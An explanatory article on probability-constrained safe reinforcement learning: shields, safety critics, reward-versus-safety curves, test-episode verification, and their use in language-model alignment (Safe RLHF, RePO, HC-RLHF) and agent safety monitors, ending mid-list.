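| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, multiplier | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield / shield |
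|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 / 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 / 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 / 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 / 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 / 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% to 97%, without a noticeable loss of score. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that scores stayed about the same because safe play also helps an agent do well in these games, which will not be true of every task. They ran each agent only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

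### Looking further ahead

Simulating more futures does not correct errors in the model, and small errors add up over a long look-ahead. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% per step but the model predicts 0.3%. Over 30 steps, the true risk is 3.0% and the predicted risk is 8.6%, so a shield with $h = 0.95$ blocks an action it should allow. Over 100 steps, the true risk is 9.5% and the predicted risk is 26%. If the model instead underestimates the risk, the shield allows actions it should block.

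Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a learned model is accurate enough if its predicted distribution of next states differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon/N$ in total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The estimate then needs four times as many futures as with a perfect model. For their margin of $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and look-ahead of $N = 30$ steps, the permitted model error is 0.003 per step. With 512 futures, the theorem still allows a 25% chance that the estimate is off by more than the margin. They train the world model to reduce its prediction error, but do not show that the error falls to 0.003 in Atari games.

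They therefore simulate only 15 steps and use a safety critic to estimate the cost of what comes after. This helps with the irrecoverable states described above. In an example from their earlier paper, a conveyor belt ends in a vat of acid beyond the robot's look-ahead. A critic can learn from past falls that the belt itself is dangerous.

The critic extends the look-ahead to 30 steps but makes the safety test less reliable. Each violation costs $C$, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and a simulated future counts as safe if its total cost is below $\gamma^{N-1}C$, the cost of one violation at the last step. This test is exact if the simulation covers all N steps, but the critic predicts an average cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 30$, the cutoff is about $0.75\,C$. A future that is safe for 15 steps and ends in a state with a 50% chance of an immediate violation has a predicted cost of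 about $0.5\,C$, so the shield counts it as safe.

Computing time can also limit the look-ahead. It grows roughly in proportion to N for simulated futures and for the backward recursion. It grows much faster for the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), where the designer writes the safety knowledge as logical rules with probabilities, for example that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. A program compiles the rules into a circuit that calculates the safety of each action. In a game with moving fire ghosts, each additional step of look-ahead requires sensors for more squares around the agent, and the circuit has to handle their combinations.

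| Look-ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – | – |

The last two columns are normalised. Adding a second step of look-ahead improved safety the most, and at four steps the calculation was far too slow for a game.

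### A safety critic without a model

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, do without simulation altogether. Their critic learns from experience to estimate the probability $V(s)$ of a future violation from state $s$, with no fixed horizon. A second network estimates $A(s,a)$, the change in this risk that action $a$ would cause on average. In its simplest form, the rule is

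$$A(s,a) \le \delta - V(s).$$

With a risk allowance of 20%, an agent whose current risk is 10% may take an action that raises it by up to 10 percentage points. An agent whose risk is 30% must take one that lowers it by at least 10 points. If the proposed action would exceed this limit, the algorithm adjusts it step by step in the direction that reduces the predicted risk. This suits robot arms, whose possible movements cannot be listed and checked one at a time.

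Adding $V(s)$ to both sides shows that the rule limits the average risk in the next state to $\delta$. The rule guarantees only this, and only if the critic is accurate. The agent is allowed the same risk again at every step, so the risk over a long run can exceed $\delta$. The critic also discounts later violations, although the proof treats its output as an undiscounted probability.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick a tomato without hitting other tomatoes or a moving cylinder that stood in for a person. They set $\delta = 0.2$ and ran 50 episodes. Plain PPO succeeded in 86% of episodes, with an average of 3.6 collisions. The new method succeeded in 62%, with 0.24 collisions, and the better of two other safe methods succeeded in 56%, with 0.88. On a humanoid robot that reached for fruit, the new method again had the fewest collisions, but it succeeded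 in 50% of episodes, slightly below the 52% for one of the other safe methods.

In a simulated reaching task, lowering $\delta$ from 1 (no corrections) to 0.2 reduced the safety cost from 0.05 to 0.003 and raised the return. Lowering it further to 0.05 made the robot hardly any safer and undid much of the increase in return.

### How filtering differs from optimising a policy

A shield that applies the threshold to each action separately can be stricter than a whole-episode constraint, just as the rolling constraint can. With $h = 0.95$, the shield always blocks the delivery robot's shortcut, so the robot earns 6 instead of 8.0.

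The same shield can also be too lenient. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that faces three steps. At each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of a violation. The third step carries an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the limit is 20%. If the agent takes the first risky action and then the harmless one, its total risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$, so the shield allows the risky action. If the agent survives, the same calculation at the second step gives 19% again, and the shield allows that risky action too. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%, which exceeds the limit.

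Remembering past risks helps but cannot solve the problem completely. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an unsafe one that always causes a violation, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has a 100% risk. When the agent proposes the unsafe action in the left room, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right one. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states in which any shield must either let some policy exceed the limit or interfere with a policy that meets it.

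The budget method avoids this difficulty because the agent declares in advance how it will divide the risk between the rooms. Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from records of earlier runs. The shield first allows only the safest actions. It then adds recorded choices one at a time, each tied to the history that led to it, as long as the most dangerous policy it would allow still meets the limit.

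The test used a simulated delivery drone with a 20% limit on the probability of a crash. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward crashed with probability 24%. A common type of shield that evaluates each step separately allowed every action and left the risk at 24%. A shield that permits only the safest actions removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The new shield allowed 66% of them, with a crash probability of 20%. Without using the history, it allowed only 24% of the choices.

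Filtering can also interfere with learning. Yang and colleagues point out that when a shield rejects actions, a policy-gradient algorithm usually updates the policy as if the accepted actions had come from the policy itself. The agent may then settle on a poor policy even if the shield is always right. Their shield changes the policy's probabilities instead of rejecting actions:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s).$$

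If two equally likely actions have a 90% and a 30% chance of being safe, the method changes their probabilities to 75% and 25%. Training accounts for this change by computing the gradient through the formula, and adds a penalty for unsafe policies. Across three simulated games with perfect sensors, the method led to 26% fewer violations and a 5% higher return than a shield that rejects actions. However, it does not enforce a threshold. In the two-action example, it raises the probability of a safe step from 60% to 75%, whatever value of $h$ the designer wants.

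## What does a higher threshold cost in reward?

Raising the threshold $h$ rules out some policies and allows no new ones, so the best achievable reward stays the same or falls. For the delivery robot, it falls by 0.4 for every extra percentage point of safety between 90% and 100%. For a real robot, nobody knows this number in advance. Experiments can only compare trained policies, which may be far from the best ones, and at high thresholds, measuring how safe a policy is takes many test episodes.

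### The curve of best reward

Let $R(h)$ be the highest return of any policy whose episodes are free of violations with probability at least $h$. The robot's shortcut returns 10 and is 90% safe, while its detour returns 6 and is 100% safe, so

$$R(h) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } h \le 0.9 \\ 46 - 40h & \text{if } 0.9 \le h \le 1. \end{cases}$$

Below 90% the threshold has no effect, because the most rewarding policy already meets it. Above 90%, reward falls by 0.4 for each percentage point added to the threshold, or 40 per unit of probability, which is the multiplier $\lambda$ found earlier.

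When the robot has more routes to choose from, the curve gets steeper as $h$ rises. Suppose it can also take a side street that earns 9 and has a 4% chance of a slip.

| Threshold | Best policy | Return | Cost of the next percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Shortcut | 10 | 0.17 |
| 93% | Shortcut or side street, half the time each | 9.5 | 0.17 |
| 96% | Side street | 9 | 0.75 |
| 98% | Side street or detour, half the time each | 7.5 | 0.75 |
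| 100% | Detour | 6 | – |

The robot first gives up the risks that earn the least reward relative to their danger, so each further point of safety lowers the reward by at least as much as the one before. Schmid and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the agent may choose at random between policies before the episode starts.

The curve ends at the highest safety any policy can reach. If even the detour had a 1% chance of a slip, the curve would stop at 99%, and no policy could meet a threshold of 99.5%. Gaining the last few percentage points of safety can require giving up a lot of reward. In the 15-step vehicle problem described earlier, the safest policy was 94.7% safe and had more than three times the cost of the best policy at 90%.

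The curve for an expected-cost stand-in based on the union bound is lower and may end sooner. Schmid and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated vehicle whose lowest-cost positions lay inside the unsafe region. At a 10% threshold, the stand-in's cost was 4,113 and the optimum was 1,522. The gap is much wider than at the 60% threshold described earlier because the exact solution can spend most of a run in the unsafe region in nine runs out of ten, while the stand-in allows an average of only 0.9 unsafe steps per run.

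They also tried keeping the penalty on every unsafe step but measuring the policy's true safety instead of relying on the union bound. At a threshold of 10%, this lowered the cost from 4,113 to 3,330, which closes about 30% of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from penalising every unsafe step rather than the probability of any violation. Few designers would accept a threshold of 10%, but the comparison separates the two sources of loss. In their fishery problem, the stand-in has no solution at a threshold of 75%, although some policies are 75% safe.

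At some limits on the probability of a violation, an agent that has to commit to one deterministic policy can earn less than one that switches at random between two. Shen and colleagues simulated a point that travels across a map to a goal, past two round danger zones with a narrow gap between them. With a 17% limit, the best single policy they found went around both zones and earned an average reward of 0.87. Switching at random between a cautious policy and a riskier one that went through the gap earned 1.83 with the same violation probability. The advantage disappeared at a limit of about 22%, which was high enough for a single policy to go through the gap every time.

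These policies are neural networks trained to imitate an optimiser's solutions to the navigation problem for a range of safety margins. They were not trained by reinforcement learning, so the example is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but not about how well a learning algorithm can follow it.

### The price of a failure

Maximising $J_r + \lambda P(\text{no violation})$ is the same as maximising $J_r - \lambda P(\text{violation})$, because the two differ only by the constant $\lambda$. The best policy for a threshold is therefore also a best policy with no threshold and a penalty of $\lambda$ for every failed episode. Choosing $h$ sets this penalty, even if the designer never calculates it.

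For the robot with two routes, any threshold between 90% and 100% implies that a slip is as bad as losing 40 units of reward. If a slip loses the company 25 units, the shortcut is worth $10 - 0.1 \times 25 = 7.5$ on average, and the robot should always take it. If a slip loses 100 units, the shortcut is worth nothing on average, and the robot should always take the detour. Tossing a coin between the routes, as the robot does at $h = 0.95$, is optimal only if a slip loses exactly 40 units.

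The side street makes the choice less sensitive to the exact penalty for a slip. At a threshold of 96% the robot always takes the side street, and this is the best policy for any penalty between about 17 and 75. A designer who is unsure whether the penalty should be 20 or 70 would choose the same policy either way.

The same threshold can require giving up very different amounts of reward per slip avoided in different places. Suppose the company has a second warehouse where the shortcut earns only 7, with the same detour and the same risk. There, a 95% threshold gives up 10 in reward, on average, for each slip it prevents. The two robots earn 8.0 and 6.5, or 14.5 together. If the first robot always took its shortcut and the second never did, they would earn 16 with the same average number of slips. A uniform threshold may still be right if the people in both warehouses are entitled to the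 same protection, but it doesn't earn the most reward for a given average number of slips.

In Schmid and colleagues' first vehicle problem, with a 90% threshold, the multiplier was 12,645 and the average cost of a run was 7,260. One failure therefore counted as much as the cost of about 1.7 average runs, and another percentage point of safety would have raised the average cost by roughly 126.

The penalty for failure that a threshold implies can also show that the threshold is too low. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* tested a threshold of 60%. In its simplest environment, the cost of a safe run under the standard objective was about 15 higher than that of a failed run, in which the vehicle mostly stayed near its start. Mixing these two outcomes is optimal only if the penalty for failure is about 15, roughly the cost of making the trip. Anyone who thinks the delivery is worth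 more than the energy it takes should want the vehicle to set off every time.

With a threshold, the designer doesn't have to combine a chemical plant's yield and a deadly explosion in a single number, which was Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to penalties. But the optimal policy still trades yield against the risk of an explosion at some rate, $\lambda$. It seems sensible to compute $\lambda$ after training and ask whether that rate is acceptable.

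### Comparing trained policies

In theory, a whole-episode probability penalty gives at least as good a trade-off between return and the share of safe episodes as a per-step penalty. By definition, a policy that maximises return plus $\lambda$ times the probability of a safe episode has at least as high a return as any equally safe policy of the same class. An experiment can only test whether training gets close enough to the optimum for the advantage to appear.

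Chen and colleagues tested this on a map with five obstacles and episodes of 20 steps. They trained policies with a range of fixed penalties, applied either to every unsafe step or to the whole episode, and ran each policy for 500 test episodes from random starting points. At equal safety, the whole-episode penalty gave a higher return overall. The result was similar in a second task with one large obstacle, 100-step episodes and a much simpler policy with 16 adjustable numbers. As safety rose, the upper limit on this advantage given by their Theorem 1 fell in the first task but not in the second.

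The comparison is fairly convincing because it sweeps the penalties, so it doesn't depend on which budget the experimenters consider equivalent to which threshold. The tasks were small, though, and in Chen and Paternain's later robot experiments, training with the whole-episode signal lost most of the return. The advantage exists in principle, but a learning algorithm can easily fail to achieve it.

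The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad. Chen and colleagues added a speed limit that applied at every step of an episode, which could last up to 1,000 steps, and aimed for 95% of episodes to be safe. They trained each method ten times and tested each policy on 200 episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
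| No constraint | 84.3% | Above 200, which counts as solving the task |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% | Lower |
| Probability constraint, episode outcome | 93.3% | Similar to expected cost |
| Probability constraint, safety critic | 95.3% | Close to no constraint |

For a policy that is 95% safe, the standard error from 200 episodes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

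A single run therefore cannot distinguish 94% from 96%. Averaging ten runs reduces this error to about 0.5 points, so luck in the test episodes does not explain the difference between 89.0% and 93.3%. Differences between training runs add uncertainty. The critic's 95.3% is within one standard error of the target, so its true value could also be slightly below the target.

The baseline's 89.0% safety rate is odd, because an expected-cost constraint tightened according to the union bound should make the policy safer than necessary. For a 95% target, the constraint allows an average of 0.05 violations per episode. A policy that is unsafe in 11% of episodes averages at least 0.11, more than twice that limit. If the baseline had the tightened limit, it did not satisfy its own constraint, perhaps because training had not converged.

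The other possible explanation, that the baseline had a looser budget, fits the results poorly. Chen and colleagues give the baseline's setting only as $1-\delta = 95\%$ and do not say whether the baseline converged. If the setting means that 95% of steps must be safe, the lander could commit 50 violations in a 1,000-step episode. The unconstrained lander would already meet that limit unless its unsafe episodes contained more than about 320 violations each, so the constraint should have had little effect. But the constrained lander was safer and earned less than the unconstrained one.

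In the experiment, one expected-cost baseline did worse than two probability methods, though a better-tuned baseline might have done better. Under either explanation, the experiment does not measure the loss the theory predicts, which is reward given up for excessive safety.

The third experiment used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies per method and evaluated each policy five times. The unconstrained baseline was DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, and the expected-cost baseline was DDPG with a learned multiplier.

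| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety (%) | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| Expected cost | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| Probability, safety critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

The probability method has the better averages of the two constrained methods in both tasks, but the spreads are large. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten policies, only the difference in return on CarGoal1, at nearly three standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would produce. The differences in safety are about one standard error in both tasks.

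The CarGoal1 spreads may also come from a few policies that scored 0%. For the unconstrained method, the spread of 39.94 is exactly half the mean of 79.88, as it would be if two of the ten policies scored 0% and the other eight all scored 99.85%. The expected-cost figures fit one policy at 0% and nine at about 99%. If so, the expected-cost policies were just as safe as the probability-constrained ones, except for one failed training run.

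The safety columns also probably don't show the share of safe episodes. If each evaluation is one episode, as in Lunar Lander, an average over 50 evaluations must be a multiple of 2%, and none of the six averages is. The columns may show the share of safe steps instead. In a 1,000-step episode, a 99% share would still allow ten violations, so we could learn little about the probability constraint from the table.

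Shen and colleagues also used Safety Gym, but they varied the expected-cost budget rather than $h$. They fixed the positions of the obstacles so that a solution would exist, then trained CPO and three similar algorithms with budgets from 40 to 180. The return rose with the budget. Switching at random between a cautious policy and a risky one raised the return further, but only at budgets where the curve of return against budget dipped below a straight line joining two of its points, as the theory predicts.

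For CPO and one of the other algorithms, they then measured how often a collision occurred within 3, 10 or 30 consecutive steps. They used only 25 trajectories, and they say this is why the resulting curves are unstable. The experiment therefore gives a curve of reward against expected cost and a rough conversion from expected cost to probability, but it doesn't give a curve of reward against $h$.

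Some newer experiments, such as those of Mestres and colleagues on robots and Lu and Yi on an electricity grid, give single points on such a curve. They can show which method does better at one level of safety, but not how much reward a method would lose if that level rose by another percentage point.

Measured return can even rise with the threshold. In the simulated reaching task from the previous section, a moderately tighter risk allowance raised the return. This doesn't contradict the theory, because $R(h)$ describes the best possible policies. A constraint that keeps an agent away from useless or disastrous behaviour may help it find a better policy than it would have found without the constraint.

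### How many episodes verify a threshold

A designer who has paid for a high threshold in reward will want to know whether the policy meets it. The simplest test is to run $n$ independent episodes and accept the policy if none contains a violation. A policy with a safety of exactly $h$ passes with probability $h^n$, and a less safe one passes less often. To claim a safety of at least $h$ with 95% confidence, the designer needs

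$$h^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln h} \approx \frac{3}{1-h}.$$

If one violation does occur, the claim is still possible with about 60% more episodes, provided the designer planned for this before starting.

| Threshold | Episodes with no violation | Episodes with at most one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

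If episodes last ten seconds, like those of the humanoid robots, 59 episodes take about ten minutes and 2,995 take more than eight hours, not counting the time to reset the robot. The policy must not change during the test, and the episodes must start from the same range of situations the robot will meet in use. A test in simulation verifies the policy only for the simulator.

By this standard, 200 test episodes of a Lunar Lander policy support a claim of 95% safety only if at most four are unsafe, an observed safety of at least 98%. Even if every episode were safe, 50 episodes would support a claim of only 94%, and 25 would support only 89%.

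Requiring a policy to pass the test also reduces reward, because a policy that barely meets the threshold will usually fail. The delivery robot that chooses between its routes by coin toss is exactly 95% safe, but it passes the 59-episode test only 5% of the time. The next table shows how safe the robot has to be to pass nine times out of ten, and how much reward it then earns.

| Test episodes | Unsafe episodes allowed | Safety needed | Return |
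|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 99.8% | 6.07 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 96.9% | 7.25 |
| 10,000 | 463 | 95.6% | 7.75 |

With 59 test episodes, the robot has to give up nearly all the reward it could gain from the shortcut. A longer test lets it keep most of that reward, but halving the remaining safety margin takes about four times as many episodes. Lu and Yi's lower bound implies the same growth in episodes, in the worst case, for learning a policy that is certain enough to be safe.

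This makes the expected-cost stand-in look less wasteful. With a budget of 0.05, it produces a robot that is 99.5% safe and earns a reward of 6.2, compared with 8.0 under the exact constraint. That robot passes the 59-episode test about three times in four. If a designer can run only a short test, they would have to give up much of that difference in reward anyway to have a good chance of passing.

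Repeating the test on new policies until one passes makes the result unreliable. A designer who trains 14 policies that are all slightly less than 95% safe, and tests each for 59 episodes, has about an even chance of seeing at least one pass. To prevent this, the designer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. By the union bound, the total stays within 5% if each of the 14 tests has an error probability of at most 0.36%, which requires 110 episodes without a violation instead of 59.

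## Which kind of constraint is used for language models and software agents?

The same choice arises when the policy is a language model, a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most published methods for limiting harmful text constrain its expected cost. Several newer methods involve a probability, but not always the probability of harm.

### Steps, violations and costs

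*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The transition is deterministic because the new token is added to the text. Training more often treats the whole reply as one action, so an episode has a single step. For an *agent*, here a language model that can use software tools, *ToolSafe* (2026) defines a step as some reasoning and a planned tool call, after which the environment returns a result.

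| | Token by token | Reply by reply | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt | Task and history so far |
| One step | Next token | Whole reply | Tool call |
| Episode | One reply | One reply | Whole task |
| Typical violation | Total harm score over a budget | Harmful reply | Forbidden or irreversible action |

*AgentBoundary* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent proposes or executes a forbidden side effect, so a blocked attempt to delete the wrong files would count too.

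When an episode is a single reply, the look-ahead horizon is one step. The two kinds of constraint would then be the same if every harmful reply had a cost of 1 and every other reply had a cost of 0. They differ in practice because the cost is usually a score from a learned *cost model*, and that score can be very high for one reply and negative for another.

### Safe RLHF

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and for harm, and marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model $r(x,y)$ learned to score the helpfulness of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A cost model $c(x,y)$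 learned to score harmful replies above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the strictest requirement, $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every reply. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\max_\pi \; E[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c(x,y)] \le d .$$

The usual primal-dual loop adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$. The budget $d$ is meant to control the probability of a harmful reply, but it does so only indirectly, because it limits the average score. When scores can be negative, a limit on the average does not limit how many are positive.

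They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. On the test prompts, human raters found 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and they also rated the final model more helpful. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, the adjustable multiplier gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The constraint does not account for all of the drop in harm, because from the second round on, researchers also looked for prompts that drew harmful replies from the model and added them to its training data. The method does not cover conversations longer than a single exchange.

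Researchers still build on this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the trade-off between reward and cost but applies it while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### When harmless replies offset harmful ones

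Suppose a model answers two prompts with replies whose costs are −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one reply is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and call the problem "safety compensation". It adds to the general objection to averages, because a very harmless reply can cancel a harmful one, which is impossible when the cost is a count of violations that never goes below zero.

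In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer. This is expected, because the primal-dual loop lowers $\lambda$ towards zero when the average cost is below the limit.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, replaces $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$. All harmless replies then cost 0, so the average can be 0 only if the model never gives a harmful reply. The constraint is therefore a probability constraint with $h = 1$, written as an expected cost with a budget of zero. After each batch, RePO updates the multiplier to

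$$\min\big(\lambda + \eta\,\overline{\max(c,0)},\; \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

where the bar means the average over the batch. The multiplier can rise but never fall. Harmless replies in the batch train the model only to be more helpful, while harmful ones train it on a weighted mixture of reward and cost.

A language model normally gives every token some probability, so a harmful reply is always possible and no model strictly meets the constraint. In a long enough run, $\lambda$ would reach its cap, and RePO would become ordinary training with a fixed penalty for harmful replies. RePO still worked better than Safe RLHF in tests by Peng and colleagues. The table shows the change in helpfulness from the starting model, the average cost, and the share of replies that the cost model and GPT-4 rated safe.

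| Model and method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, start | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

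Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero for both models, yet the cost model still scored 9% of one model's replies and 23% of the other's as harmful. The cost model's percentages probably make RePO look safer than it is, because the same cost model guided RePO's training. GPT-4 judged replies to largely different prompts and rated far fewer of them safe, but it ranked the two methods in the same order.

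### Confidence that an average is low

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a probability to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires

$$P\big(E[c(x,y)] \le d\big) \ge 1-f .$$

This resembles a probability constraint, but the outer probability is over the data that the algorithm happens to receive. The number $f$ limits how often the algorithm returns a model whose *average* cost is too high. It does not limit how often that model gives a harmful reply. The procedure has four steps:

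1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must not exceed $d$.
3. Collect the model's replies to the test prompts and calculate an upper confidence limit for the average cost.
4. Return the model if this upper limit is at most $d$, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

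A model that gives half its replies a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of +5 would pass easily. Its average is −2.5 and its standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test replies and $f = 0.1$, the upper confidence limit is

$$-2.5 + 1.28 \times \frac{7.5}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx -2.35,$$

well below a budget of 0. More test replies would make the designer more certain of the average, but half the replies would still be harmful. The constraint that Tangri and Calliess derived from Cantelli's inequality also adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, but that multiple does not shrink as data accumulate. At a risk allowance of 10% it is 3, which gives $-2.5 + 3 \times 7.5 = 20$, and the model fails.

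The budget's meaning is also less clear than in Safe RLHF, where Dai and colleagues used safety labels to place the boundary between harmful and harmless replies at a score of 0. The cost model in HC-RLHF learns only from comparisons between replies. Adding the same constant to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged, so training does not set the boundary at 0.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with 1,000 training examples and $f = 0.1$, and it never returned a model over budget. Thirty successes would be just enough to show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence if the trials were independent, but these trials resampled the same data. Another test used one run for each of five budgets from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met every budget, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which won't hold if people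 look for ways around the model's training.

### Limits on how often harm occurs

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, come closer to a limit on frequency. They study models that become less safe when fine-tuned on new data. For each of 5,000 examples of safe replies, they measure $z$, the increase in the model's loss, which shows how much less likely the reply has become. In their main experiments, they allow at most 5% of the examples to have $z > 0.1$.

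Gradient methods cannot work with a simple count, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a quantity that is never smaller, the average of $\max(1 + 10(z - 0.1),\, 0)$. This simplifies to $\max(10z, 0)$, and the constraint becomes

$$E[\max(z,0)] \le 0.005 .$$

By Markov's inequality, the share of examples with $z > 0.1$ is then at most $0.005/0.1$, or 5%. In effect, the model trains under a stricter expected-cost constraint, with the same kind of cost as in RePO.

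The 5% limits how many examples the model may become noticeably worse on, not how many of its replies may be harmful. In one test, half the new training data was harmful and the rest taught a 4-billion-parameter model to classify film reviews. The method kept the model's safety near its original level, which was poor. The model gave harmful replies to 34% of harmful test prompts after this training, compared with 35% before it and 55% after training without the constraint.

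In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, every quantile of the new model's costs would be no higher than the reference model's. But their training constraint adds up the improvements and leaves out any quantiles that got worse. They acknowledge that meeting it does not guarantee an improvement at every quantile. Better ordinary replies could satisfy the constraint even if the worst replies became more harmful. A designer can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the highest costs.

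Rare harmful replies, like other rare violations, give a training algorithm little to learn from. The method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore samples low-reward replies more often than the model would produce them.

Ji and colleagues set the strictest limit, requiring the total cost of a reply to stay within a budget with probability one. The look-ahead horizon is the length of the reply in tokens. Costs cannot be negative, so harmless text later in a reply cannot make up for harmful text earlier. As in other methods that limit an episode's total cost, the state is augmented with the remaining budget. Running out of budget carries an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues prove that if this augmented problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely.

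Their practical method, InferenceGuard, does not change the model's weights. It samples several continuations of the text, keeps the most promising, and repeats this until the reply is complete. A small critic uses the model's internal state to predict whether each continuation will end within budget. With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's replies within the limit, and 100% of those from Beaver-v3, which had already gone through three rounds of Safe RLHF. The roughly 9% of Alpaca replies that exceeded the budget do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes an exact solution, while the search samples a limited number of continuations and relies on an imperfect critic. The experiments did not cover *jailbreaks*, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training.

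### Agents that take many steps

Small risks add up over a long series of tool calls, so the look-ahead horizon matters much more for agents than for single replies. However, none of these papers or the agent papers that follow reports that a developer has trained a deployed model under an N-step probability constraint. Companies need not publish their training objectives, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about what they do in private. The largest model in the training experiments has 9 billion parameters.

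Researchers use probabilities over many steps to measure and monitor agents. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) uses a budget-limited search to find runs an agent could produce, then scores the agent by how much of their probability falls on safe runs. The monitor in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives a task a risk budget. If the estimated tail risk of a step exceeds the remaining budget, the monitor rejects the step, returns the agent to its previous state and rules out that action.

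Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard* (originally called Pro2Guard), apply a threshold to the predicted probability of staying safe. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works as follows:

1. An expert defines the unsafe state through yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.
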